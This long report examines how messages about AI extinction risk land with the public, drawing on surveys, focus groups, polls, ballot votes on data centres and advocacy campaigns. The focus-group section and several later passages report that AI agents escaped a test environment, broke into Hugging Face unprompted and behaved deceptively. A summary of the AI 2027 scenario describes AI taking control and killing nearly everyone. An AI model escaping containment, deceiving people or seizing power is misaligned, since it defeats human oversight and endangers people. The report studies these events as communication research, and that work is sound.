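A survey of about 2,100 Americans gives limited evidence on whether people dislike the names of ideas such as longtermism or the ideas themselves. It showed some people only the names, some only the descriptions and some both. Longtermism did badly in every version, so the name can't be the whole problem. Most of the other unfamiliar terms were more popular when people saw a description. Many people who saw only a name gave a neutral answer. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was fairly popular by name alone, but "existential security" was not.

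In the third survey, about 1,400 Americans rated causes described in either moderate or more controversial terms. The moderate text on AI was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, while the controversial one mentioned threats that could lead to human extinction. People generally liked the controversial descriptions less, but the size of the gap varied widely between causes. For pandemics, a description that mentioned the destruction of humanity was as popular as one about stronger health systems. Rethink Priorities thinks the recent pandemic may have made such language sound less alarmist. If so, living through a smaller disaster could make people more tolerant of talk about a larger one.

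The two descriptions in each pair differed in several ways, so Rethink Priorities could not tell whether people disliked the word "extinction" or something else. The organisation calls these surveys pilots and advises readers not to rely on them too heavily. The surveys measured how much people liked each item, and each person rated several, which encourages people to compare them.

Forecasters did badly at guessing the results. Rethink Priorities set up six questions on Manifold, a website where people bet on predictions, and the majority view was wrong on four of them. For instance, bettors wrongly expected effective giving to beat both AI safety and pandemic preparedness. Professional writers were also no better than chance at picking winning headlines, and both findings are reasons to test a label before adopting it. According to Manifund, later studies found that phrases containing "doing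 good better", an established slogan in effective altruism, did consistently worse than others.

### Focus groups before and after a real incident

Focus groups can reveal why people reject a message, but they don't give precise measurements. Engagious, an American messaging firm, runs monthly focus groups of swing voters with NPR (NPR, *5 takeaways from a year of listening to swing voters*, 2026). It specialises in dial tests, in which participants continuously rate a script as they hear it, so researchers can see which sentences raise or lower their ratings. It has run these tests online since 2020.

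Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups on AI risk, held in late July and mid-August 2026. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women took part. The firm expected the best script to begin with AI problems people already recognise, use the credibility this earns to introduce catastrophic risk, and then call for regulation.

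In July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants tended to see the future dangers as conjecture.

The firm could then also use a real event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents behaved deceptively, and no one had told them to attack Hugging Face.

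For the August groups, Engagious replaced the company leaders' warnings with a simple account of this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a sizable persuasive effect and says participants stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering.

The incident was specific, recent and easy to describe, but the script used it to support a warning about a broad danger. Tversky and Kahneman's work on availability suggests that such an example would make the broad danger seem more likely. The incident also had very little to do with the participants' own lives. Probably few of them had used Hugging Face, and the incident threatened no children or jobs. This counts against the idea that people can engage with loss of control over AI only through a personal connection.

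Participants also mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and other science fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues had feared that such films make an AI takeover seem like a matter for superheroes. In August the script acknowledged the resemblance to Hollywood, and Engagious thinks the films gave people a familiar reference point. Films may make a danger seem silly until something like it happens, after which they may help people picture it.

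These groups can't show how large the effect was, or even that the incident caused it. Engagious doesn't state how many people took part, and focus groups are small. There was no control group, and the firm compared sessions held weeks apart. The August script also replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which AI users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing", which scored much better. A simple experiment could settle both questions by giving one random half of a large sample the leaders' warnings and the other half the account of the incident.

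The groups also provide no evidence that the opening about familiar problems was necessary, because every participant heard about jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy before the future dangers. The Hugging Face story might have worked as well in the first sentence.

In the July groups, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. In August the proposals included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Campaigners who mainly want these measures may not need to convince people about extinction first. However, broad approval in a focus group doesn't mean that anyone will act on it, and worry may still determine how hard people push.

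Conservatives were more willing to accept particular measures than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals liked the measures but doubted that the government would enforce them competently. Being specific helped here, but the specifics were about the remedy rather than the danger. A British dial test of five AI policy messages had a similar result. According to *UK Compass*, a report on British voters, the strongest messages named who is responsible, what choice they are making, what is at stake and what should be done. A message about a broad danger can include all of these.

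### A book talk at Harvard

The Harvard book talk in March 2026 gave people about an hour on the broadest possible warning, whereas a MaxDiff message is one sentence and a dial test lasts minutes. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about the book whose title Trippenbach and colleagues expected people to dismiss. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

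In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report the results of surveying the event's audience. They asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming companies develop it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89.

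The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, while the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose one of seven ranges, and the medians are the midpoints of the 40–60% and 60–80% ranges, so the median can shift by 20 points when a few people move up one range. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down.

People who had known least about the subject changed most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

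| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The ten experts are too few to support any conclusion, since the fall among them came from two people. The pattern among the rest resembles the results of the As-If Machine, which changed attitudes mainly among people who knew little about an issue.

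If talk of extinction made newcomers defensive, some of the 15 people with little knowledge of the subject might have become less worried, but none did. However, these people had chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate of that risk was 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023.

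Soares also had an interest in the result because he co-authored both the book and the study. The answers were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to please a speaker but doesn't remove it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the argument annoyed them, the matched answers make the talk look more persuasive than it was.

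## Polls, votes and the rise of AI worry in 2026

Unlike the organisers of the Harvard talk, pollsters question people who have shown no special interest in AI. In 2026, many of these people also said that AI could end humanity, but very few treated it as a political priority.

### Expecting extinction and ranking other issues first

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that the magazine ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. They made up about 93% of those who thought extinction likely.

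The rest of the breakdown follows by subtraction.

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not think so, or unsure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI highly (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Because the published percentages are rounded, the true difference could be close to zero. Expecting extinction had little or no connection with ranking AI highly. About two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly did not think extinction was likely, so they presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

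The title overstates the result by saying these voters "don't care". Each voter could choose only two issues, so someone who ranked AI third, behind the cost of living and healthcare, would have left it out.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger of AI stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but supported bans in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022, and opinion moved only once the Supreme Court had overturned it.

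The abortion example fits another explanation equally well. After the ruling, voters knew which party to blame and could vote against it, whereas on AI they see little difference between the parties. In a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A voter who expects both parties to fail has little reason to choose between them on AI, however frightening it seems. If this explanation is right, voters lack anything useful to do, and making the danger feel closer would not change that.

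### Narrow problems rank low too

Gallup asks an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and sorts the answers into categories. AI presumably falls under "advancement of computers/technology". According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% of people gave an answer in that category in August and September 2026, up from less than 0.5% in May, June and July. The July survey, Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), covered 1,200 people, so fewer than six gave such an answer.

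Gallup's stated margin of error of four percentage points applies to answers near 50%. For an answer near 1%, the margin is roughly one point, so the small rise in August could be chance, though a jump to 5% would have been obvious.

Anyone who takes the 1% as proof that people ignore broad dangers should look at the rest of the September table.

| Problem | Share naming it, September 2026 |
|---|---|
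| The government or poor leadership | 30% |
| Cost of living or inflation | 13% |
| The economy in general | 11% |
| Immigration | 10% |
| Unemployment or jobs | 1% |
| Environment, pollution or climate change | 1% |
| Terrorism | 1% |
| Computers and technology | 1% |
| Guns or gun control | Below 0.5% |
| School shootings | No mentions |

Nobody named school shootings, one of the most specific and frightening threats, though some people who had them in mind may have said "guns" or "crime". The top answers are very broad problems that people also encounter all the time, in shops and in the news. Gallup's method somewhat favours broad answers, because the question is about the whole country and a wide category collects more answers. Still, nothing here suggests that a threat gains political priority by being narrow.

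AI ranks far higher when polls name specific dangers. In spring 2026 Chapman University in California asked Americans how much they feared a long list of things. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. Both ranked above climate change, and no fear about AI had reached the top ten before. Narrower fears closer to ordinary life, that AI would replace people at work or harm personal relationships, ranked lower, though still in the top 25. This is the opposite of what the usual advice would lead one to expect.

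### The September polls

The news about AI became more alarming over the summer. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. By September, even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

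Several pollsters asked about AI in the second half of September 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In AP-NORC's poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

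Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it.

The second result matters to groups that warn about loss of control, since more people chose the users of AI than AI itself as the greater fear. Both answers were about harm to humanity, so the result doesn't show a preference for narrower threats. Respondents had to pick one answer even if both terrified them, so the share who worry about autonomous agents may be higher than the third who chose them.

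Worry that was high in September may have been high before then, so measuring a rise requires earlier answers to the same question. The best long comparison comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

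Democrats and Republicans lived through the same incidents and could hear the same warnings, so politics probably affected how they responded. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, before Trump returned to office, Democrats were more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest (56% against 45%). Liberals may have turned against AI partly because they associate it with Trump, who resists regulating it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that by mid-September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

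Other questions divided people less. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and similar shares of each party wanted the government to keep it under human control. A group that needs votes from both parties might therefore win more support by talking about control than about extinction. This suggestion rests on comparing different questions from different polls, so it still needs to be tested.

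Worry about harms closer to daily life had been growing well before September. Quinnipiac had asked in earlier polls whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports the March results. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) covers workers' fears for their own jobs, and Gallup (2026) covers expectations for employment nationwide. Rutgers tracked anger about AI.

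| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Workers who worry that technology will make their job obsolete | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| AI will reduce the number of American jobs within ten years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) |

The first row is the most useful because it has readings from before and after the summer. Expectations of harm in daily life rose by 11 points in the year to March and then stayed about the same, even after the break-in and the leaders' warnings. The September news does not seem to have made people expect more harm to themselves, though it may have affected how much they worry about human survival.

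The jobs figures also help explain the gap between concern and priority. Nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, yet only 1% told Gallup in September that unemployment was the country's most important problem. Jobs are a familiar, personal subject and were the best-performing theme in the preference test by Trippenbach and colleagues, but worry about losing them, like worry about extinction, had not become a leading priority.

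### After September

Gallup's September interviews began on the first of the month, too early to capture the full effect of the warnings on how highly people prioritized AI. In late October, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. Gallup then interviewed 1,002 adults between 4 and 19 November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Satisfaction With Country’s Direction Falls to 18% in Gallup Poll* (2026), 20% named inflation as the most important issue, up from 13% in September, and 16% named the economy, up from 11%.

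AI could have risen from 1% to 3% or 4% behind these leading issues. But the economy was taking up more of the public's attention, and there is no sign that AI became one of the main issues for most voters.

Politicians may have noticed AI before voters ranked it highly. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% expected AI and data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterm elections. By early October, data centres had a prominent role in major races, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

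Whether the worry lasted is unknown, because no pollster appears to have repeated the September questions on human survival by early December. Downs's issue-attention cycle suggests that interest faded. But research from the pandemic suggests that worry about climate change outlasts attention to it. Worry about AI agents may be less settled than worry about climate change, because many people may have first thought seriously about AI agents in the summer of 2026.

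### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterms, voters in many American towns and counties decided whether to restrict the construction of data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, and the industry lost almost all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) names Harwood, North Dakota, as the one place where the industry won.

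At first sight, this strongly supports the advice to be specific. The threat was one kind of building in a known place, and the people at risk could help stop it by voting. No campaign about extinction from AI has won close to 40 elections.

Polls had pointed to the result for months. In May, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their local area, and 48% were strongly opposed. Opposition was presumably stronger where organisers had put the measures on the ballot, but it was so widespread nationally that the choice of places was not the only reason they won.

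However, the votes do not necessarily show concern about AI. Capital B reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, and people could raise the same objections to a factory that used as much water and power. Someone who uses AI every day and is optimistic about it could sensibly vote against a data centre nearby, and someone who fears that AI will cause extinction could vote for one because of the tax revenue. Marketplace also describes opposition to data centres as bipartisan, while worry about extinction has divided liberals from conservatives.

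A survey experiment could show how much AI adds to the opposition. Each person would read about the same building, with the same demands for water and electricity, but it would be described at random as an AI data centre, a data centre for bank records or a food-processing plant. If opposition to the AI version was much higher, the votes were partly about AI, and if it was about equal across versions, they were about land, water and bills.

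Even then, the votes would not show whether scope, closeness or the chance to decide mattered most, and the chance to decide may have been essential. Voters also face the question on a ballot whether or not they had thought about the subject beforehand, so winning a measure does not require the high salience needed to change a vote for Congress.

The lesson for a group concerned with extinction is also limited by what a town can do. If a town refuses a data centre, the company may build it in the next county, and no town can require safety tests of a model that people everywhere will use. The group might still find allies among the opponents, since fewer data centres could slow development, but it could not assume they would support the law it wants.

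### Searches, grants and laws

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment left open whether talk of extinction draws institutions away from present-day harms. The best natural test so far came in 2023, when extinction from AI suddenly became a common news topic. Late that year, an AI governance analyst who was closer to those worried about extinction than to their critics gathered several kinds of evidence on what happened to other AI issues.

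Laws and official statements showed little sign that extinction risk was crowding out other concerns about AI. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on subjects such as deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. The main counterexample is Britain's AI Safety Summit, where three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction. The fourth dealt with democracy, rights and fairness, which the organisers argued other international bodies were already handling.

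The analyst used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in each topic moved with interest in extinction, after adjusting for interest in AI generally. When searches about extinction were one standard deviation higher, searches about copyright were about 0.3 standard deviations lower, searches for "AI ethics" were about 0.1 lower, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, were about 0.3 higher. Most of the other estimates were too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

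These estimates rely on the strong assumption that nothing else affected both kinds of search. A lawsuit by artists, for instance, could raise searches about copyright in a week when nobody was discussing extinction, and the method would count this as evidence of crowding out. The simple totals are easier to interpret, and they show that interest in AI ethics, algorithmic bias and copyright was higher after extinction became news than before, while interest in autonomous weapons was lower.

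Grants are probably better evidence, because they involve real trade-offs. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, a rise from about $114,000 a year to about $443,000. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on present-day harms, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work of this kind.

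Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of this money may have been committed before the news changed. Attention to AI of every kind was also growing quickly, and present-day harms might have gained even more without the talk of extinction. The evidence makes a large, rapid diversion of money and attention in 2023 look unlikely. It cannot show what happened in 2026, when the warnings were louder and legislators had more proposals to consider.

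### A canvasser in New York

One volunteer's report suggests that ordinary voters had become more willing to discuss AI even before the summer, though this is an anecdote from someone who wanted the topic to succeed. The volunteer had spent about 160 hours since 2020 trying to persuade voters for various campaigns, and in spring 2026 worked around five shifts for Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic congressional primary in New York City who favours AI safety laws.

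Canvassers usually have to connect their candidate with whatever the voter already cares about. The volunteer brought up AI instead, and about 90% of the voters stayed for the full conversation. Four to eight conversations an hour seemed persuasive, meaning that the voter took a leaflet or gave contact details and, in the volunteer's judgment, was noticeably more likely to vote for Bores afterward. Other volunteers who cared about AI safety had similar results.

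In these conversations, the volunteer used phrases such as "we could lose control over it" and said that companies were moving too fast, but avoided asking anyone to agree that extinction was a greater worry than unemployment. Readers of the account objected that most voters would take "losing control" to mean that companies and governments would misuse AI. In September's Quinnipiac poll, more people chose human misuse than autonomous agents as the greater worry, which makes this reading plausible.

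The voters also all came from one well-educated, mostly Democratic district and had agreed to stop and talk, and nobody checked how they voted. The account is still an example of a broad danger paired with a specific request, to vote for a particular candidate in a particular primary.

### Wording and timing

The ambiguity of "losing control" also affects polls. In June, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and in September, 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The 46-point difference doesn't show a rise, because the first figure measures perceived likelihood and the second measures concern. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% would call it unlikely and might still be very concerned.

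Small differences in the answer choices can also affect poll results. When AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI, 64% called it too fast. At about the same time, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked what American companies should do, and 77% wanted them to slow down or to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

Making a question more specific can even reverse the answer. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) describes a poll in which 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers in March and April. Respondents leaned against AI in warfare generally, but more supported than opposed AI that processes targeting data in Iran, because many saw a difference between analysing information and deciding whom to attack. A campaigner who uses one application to illustrate a broad danger may therefore choose one that people support.

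The same poll gives a rough idea of what people worry about when a pollster mentions AI but no particular risk. Respondents most often mentioned a lack of regulation, lost jobs, and misinformation, including deepfakes. A few said that even the people building AI did not seem to control it. The poll was taken before the Hugging Face break-in, and the answers might be different now.

Polls are weakest at showing whether campaigners' warnings caused the rise in worry. In the months before the September polls, an AI system attacked a real company, the heads of AI firms called for a slowdown, the president refused one, and an election campaign was under way. The executives may not have been very persuasive, given that 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in them. But a warning that could lose the executives money might convince people who don't otherwise trust them.

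Interviewing the same people again would help a little. AP-NORC draws its samples from a standing panel, so in spring 2027 it could go back to the adults it questioned in September and see who had become more or less worried. It could also ask which of these events they remembered. However, people who remember the break-in may have been more worried to begin with, and they may remember it because of the warnings that followed.

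## How foresight and AI-risk organisations present their work

Organisations that work on broad dangers have to choose headlines, ways to open meetings with legislators and names for their subject before better experiments are available. Their records show which choices preceded a large audience or a new law, but seldom whether a different choice would have worked better.

### Lists, a clock and risk registers

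The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists founded in 1996, presents the world's problems as a list of 15 Global Challenges. It developed the list with Delphi surveys, in which researchers question experts in several rounds and show them each other's anonymous answers. Each challenge is a question, such as "How can everyone have sufficient clean water without conflict?", followed by a short account of trends and possible actions, mostly for governments and international bodies. The Project doesn't appear to have published readership figures for the list or an independent evaluation of its influence.

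In 2025 the Project's co-founder, Jerome Glenn, also chaired a panel on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work) for an association of former presidents of the United Nations General Assembly. The panel recommended that the Assembly hold a special session on the subject. This request is narrower than the Project's 15 open questions, and a diplomat can more easily accept or reject it.

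The World Economic Forum's annual *Global Risks Report* ranks global risks. For the 2026 edition, more than 1,300 experts judged the severity of 33 risks over two years and over ten. Harm from AI came 30th over two years and fifth over ten. The ranking gives journalists a new story every January about the top risk, but it can also make readers overlook risks lower down. For example, in January 2020, weeks before the COVID-19 pandemic, the report ranked infectious diseases tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. The press covers the report widely, but no published evaluation seems to show what governments have done because of it.

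The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, uses one symbol, the Doomsday Clock, to sum up the threats it covers. The clock first appeared in 1947, when the artist Martyl Langsdorf set it at seven minutes to midnight because that looked good on the cover. It originally represented the danger of nuclear war, and now also covers climate change, biological threats and AI. In January 2026 the *Bulletin* moved it from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, its closest setting so far.

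The Doomsday Clock is simple and famous, but it doesn't measure probability. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended before the *Bulletin* could reconsider the setting, and at five minutes in 2007. Someone who hears that the clock has moved by four seconds can't tell which danger grew or what to do about it. The *Bulletin* publishes recommendations with each setting, but they are mainly for the leaders of large countries. No published experiment seems to have tested whether seeing the clock makes people more worried or more willing to act.

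National risk registers are more specific. Britain has published one since 2008, and the 2023 edition described 89 risks. For each, the government gives a plausible worst case, a likelihood, an impact and the emergency services needed to respond. Local emergency services have a legal duty to assess risks in their area, and the national assessment helps them do so. The register therefore has users even if few members of the public read it. No figures for public readership seem to be available.

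Precise guidance can also be wrong. The 2017 edition of the register estimated that an outbreak of a new infectious disease, other than influenza, would kill up to 100 people. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 in Britain. In 2024 the official inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and criticised planners for relying on too narrow a set of scenarios. A register that described a wider range of outbreaks would have been more useful, even though it would have been less definite.

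In 2002, Britain's Foresight programme narrowed its subjects, in line with the usual advice to be specific. Its expert panels had considered whole sectors of the economy in the 1990s. The government replaced them with a few focused projects at a time, each with a sponsoring ministry and a plan for action. Evaluators at the University of Manchester concluded in 2006 that the new projects had informed national policy. A 2004 study of future flooding, for instance, helped to make the case for spending on flood defences. But because the government narrowed the subjects and made a ministry responsible for the response at the same time, the evaluators couldn't separate the effects of the two changes. They also couldn't observe what ministries would have spent without the projects.

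| Format | What it offers readers | Audience evidence | Evidence of government use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Global Challenges | Questions and possible policies | None published, it seems | No independent evaluation found |
| *Global Risks Report* | An expert ranking | Wide press coverage | No independent evaluation found |
| Doomsday Clock | One number, with advice for world leaders | Wide press coverage | No independent evaluation found |
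| British risk register | Scenarios for emergency planners | No public readership figures found | Local planners use it, and an inquiry criticised its scenarios |
| Foresight projects after 2002 | A focused study and an action plan | Sponsoring ministries | A favourable evaluation in 2006 |

The formats with the best evidence of government use gave a particular official something to do. The more famous formats probably reach far more people, but their fame is not evidence that they have influence. The simplest change for a foresight organisation would be to add, next to each danger on its list, the name of the body that should respond.

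### Warning plainly about extinction

AI-risk organisations disagree more openly about presentation, because many of them regard one outcome, human extinction, as much more important than the rest.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The organisation said that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many shared that concern. Because the statement was so short, people who disagreed about causes and remedies could all sign it. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded to this very broad warning the day after publication, saying the government was looking carefully at the risk. About a week later he announced the AI Safety Summit. He had met the heads of leading AI companies a few days before the statement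 appeared, so the summit might have happened without the statement.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted a communications strategy in 2024 that aimed to convince major powers to stop the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Nate Soares, its president, argued in a 2025 essay that more people should say "what they actually believe about AI dangers, loudly and often". In his experience, listeners treat the danger as embarrassing or absurd if the speaker seems embarrassed by it. MIRI's case for speaking bluntly also rests on its goal, because a campaign about chatbots and children might produce a good law on chatbots but would give no government a reason to negotiate a worldwide halt. A blunt title didn't stop Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* from becoming a *New York Times* bestseller.

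ControlAI has tried giving legislators plain warnings about the risk of extinction from AI. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Politicians risk little by adding their names, and those who agreed to a meeting may already have been sympathetic. The campaign has not yet produced such a law, but it is an example of legislators responding to an extinction warning that came with a specific request.

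### Starting with everyday harms

The Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations favour the opposite opening. In the summary of their joint paper, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that mobilising people around everyday concerns can make AI a political priority and create "policy demand" for structural measures. The argument has several steps:

1. Messages about jobs or children persuade people to act.
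2. Their action makes AI a priority for politicians.
3. Politicians look for structural rules and do not stop at remedies for the original harm.
4. Those rules also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Their preference test offers some support for the first step but no evidence about the other three. The best available cases for those are recent laws.

This strategy is attractive to people who worry mainly about extinction because they wouldn't need to convince a majority that superintelligent AI is possible. A parent, a union and a researcher could support the same audit for different reasons.

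### Leaving out the philosophy

In a memo written in 2022 and published the next year, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, argued that recruiters should keep warning about extinction but put less emphasis on effective altruism and longtermism. Many people had come to worry about extinction through those ideas, but the officer no longer thought anyone needed them. In the officer's view, if a catastrophe could happen soon, people have ordinary reasons to prevent it, since they and those they love might die.

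The memo also suggested that this approach is more honest. A student who joins a group about doing good and learns a year later that the organisers mainly hoped to recruit AI researchers may feel misled. But the officer conceded a serious counterargument, that few of the people then working full-time on AI or biological risk seemed to have entered the field through a message about existential risk alone. That is weak evidence against the approach, because few groups had tried it.

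### A catastrophe told month by month

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a very broad story in unusual detail. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that take over more and more of its research, while the United States and China race each other. In one ending, the race continues and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, though very few of them hold power.

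Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, volunteered to rewrite the project forecasters' material in an engaging style, another group designed the website, and hundreds of people reviewed drafts. Within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, almost a million people had visited the site and 166,000 had watched one long interview about the forecast. In May, Vice-President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read the forecast.

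A careers charity later made a video about the *AI 2027* scenario. Its next video, on a different AI story, passed a million views, but the *AI 2027* video still drew more viewers on most days. Viewers watched only 29% of one video and 35% of the other on average. The scenario did less well in China. An analysis of Chinese-language discussion found that many posts attracted few readers and some treated it as science fiction.

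These figures show that a broad danger can attract a large audience when a writer makes it concrete, but not how much the concreteness contributed. *AI 2027* also had a famous co-author, a well-designed website and a lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise it. Its team could have learned more by showing half of the visitors the story and half a plain summary of the same forecast, then asking both groups a month later what they believed.

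A detailed story can also make a forecast seem more likely than it should. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second event includes the first, so it can't be more likely, but the second group gave it a probability about three times as high. A writer who uses a scenario like *AI 2027* should therefore say that it is one path among many, and give a separate probability for the broad outcome.

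### Two California laws

California passed laws on both a specific threat and a broad challenge within a few weeks in 2025. These laws are a useful test of whether campaigns on present-day harms lead to rules that also cover catastrophic risks.

The campaign for the chatbot law, SB 243, closely followed the usual advice. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* reports that high-profile incidents and lawsuits had drawn legislators' attention to companion chatbots. Senator Steve Padilla held a press conference with Megan Garcia, who also testified at several hearings. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after forming an attachment to a chatbot. According to a California State Senate press release, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature when the death of another teenager, Adam Raine, became news.

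An early version of California's SB 243 would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required regular independent audits. The state's paediatricians and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, supported it, according to the California Legislature. After legislators narrowed the bill and removed the audits, Common Sense Media and another group, Tech Oversight, withdrew their support and backed a stricter bill, AB 1064, CalMatters (2025) reports. They objected to the "industry-friendly exemptions" in SB 243, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). An association of technology companies came to support the weakened bill. In October Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

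SB 53 concerns "frontier" models, the largest and most powerful AI systems. Its campaign did not centre on an individual victim. The bill grew out of SB 1047, a stricter bill from 2024 whose sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to the California State Senate. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts for recommendations. Their report, published in June 2025, mentioned hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. According to Encode AI (2025), a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener then expanded the bill to put the report's advice into law.

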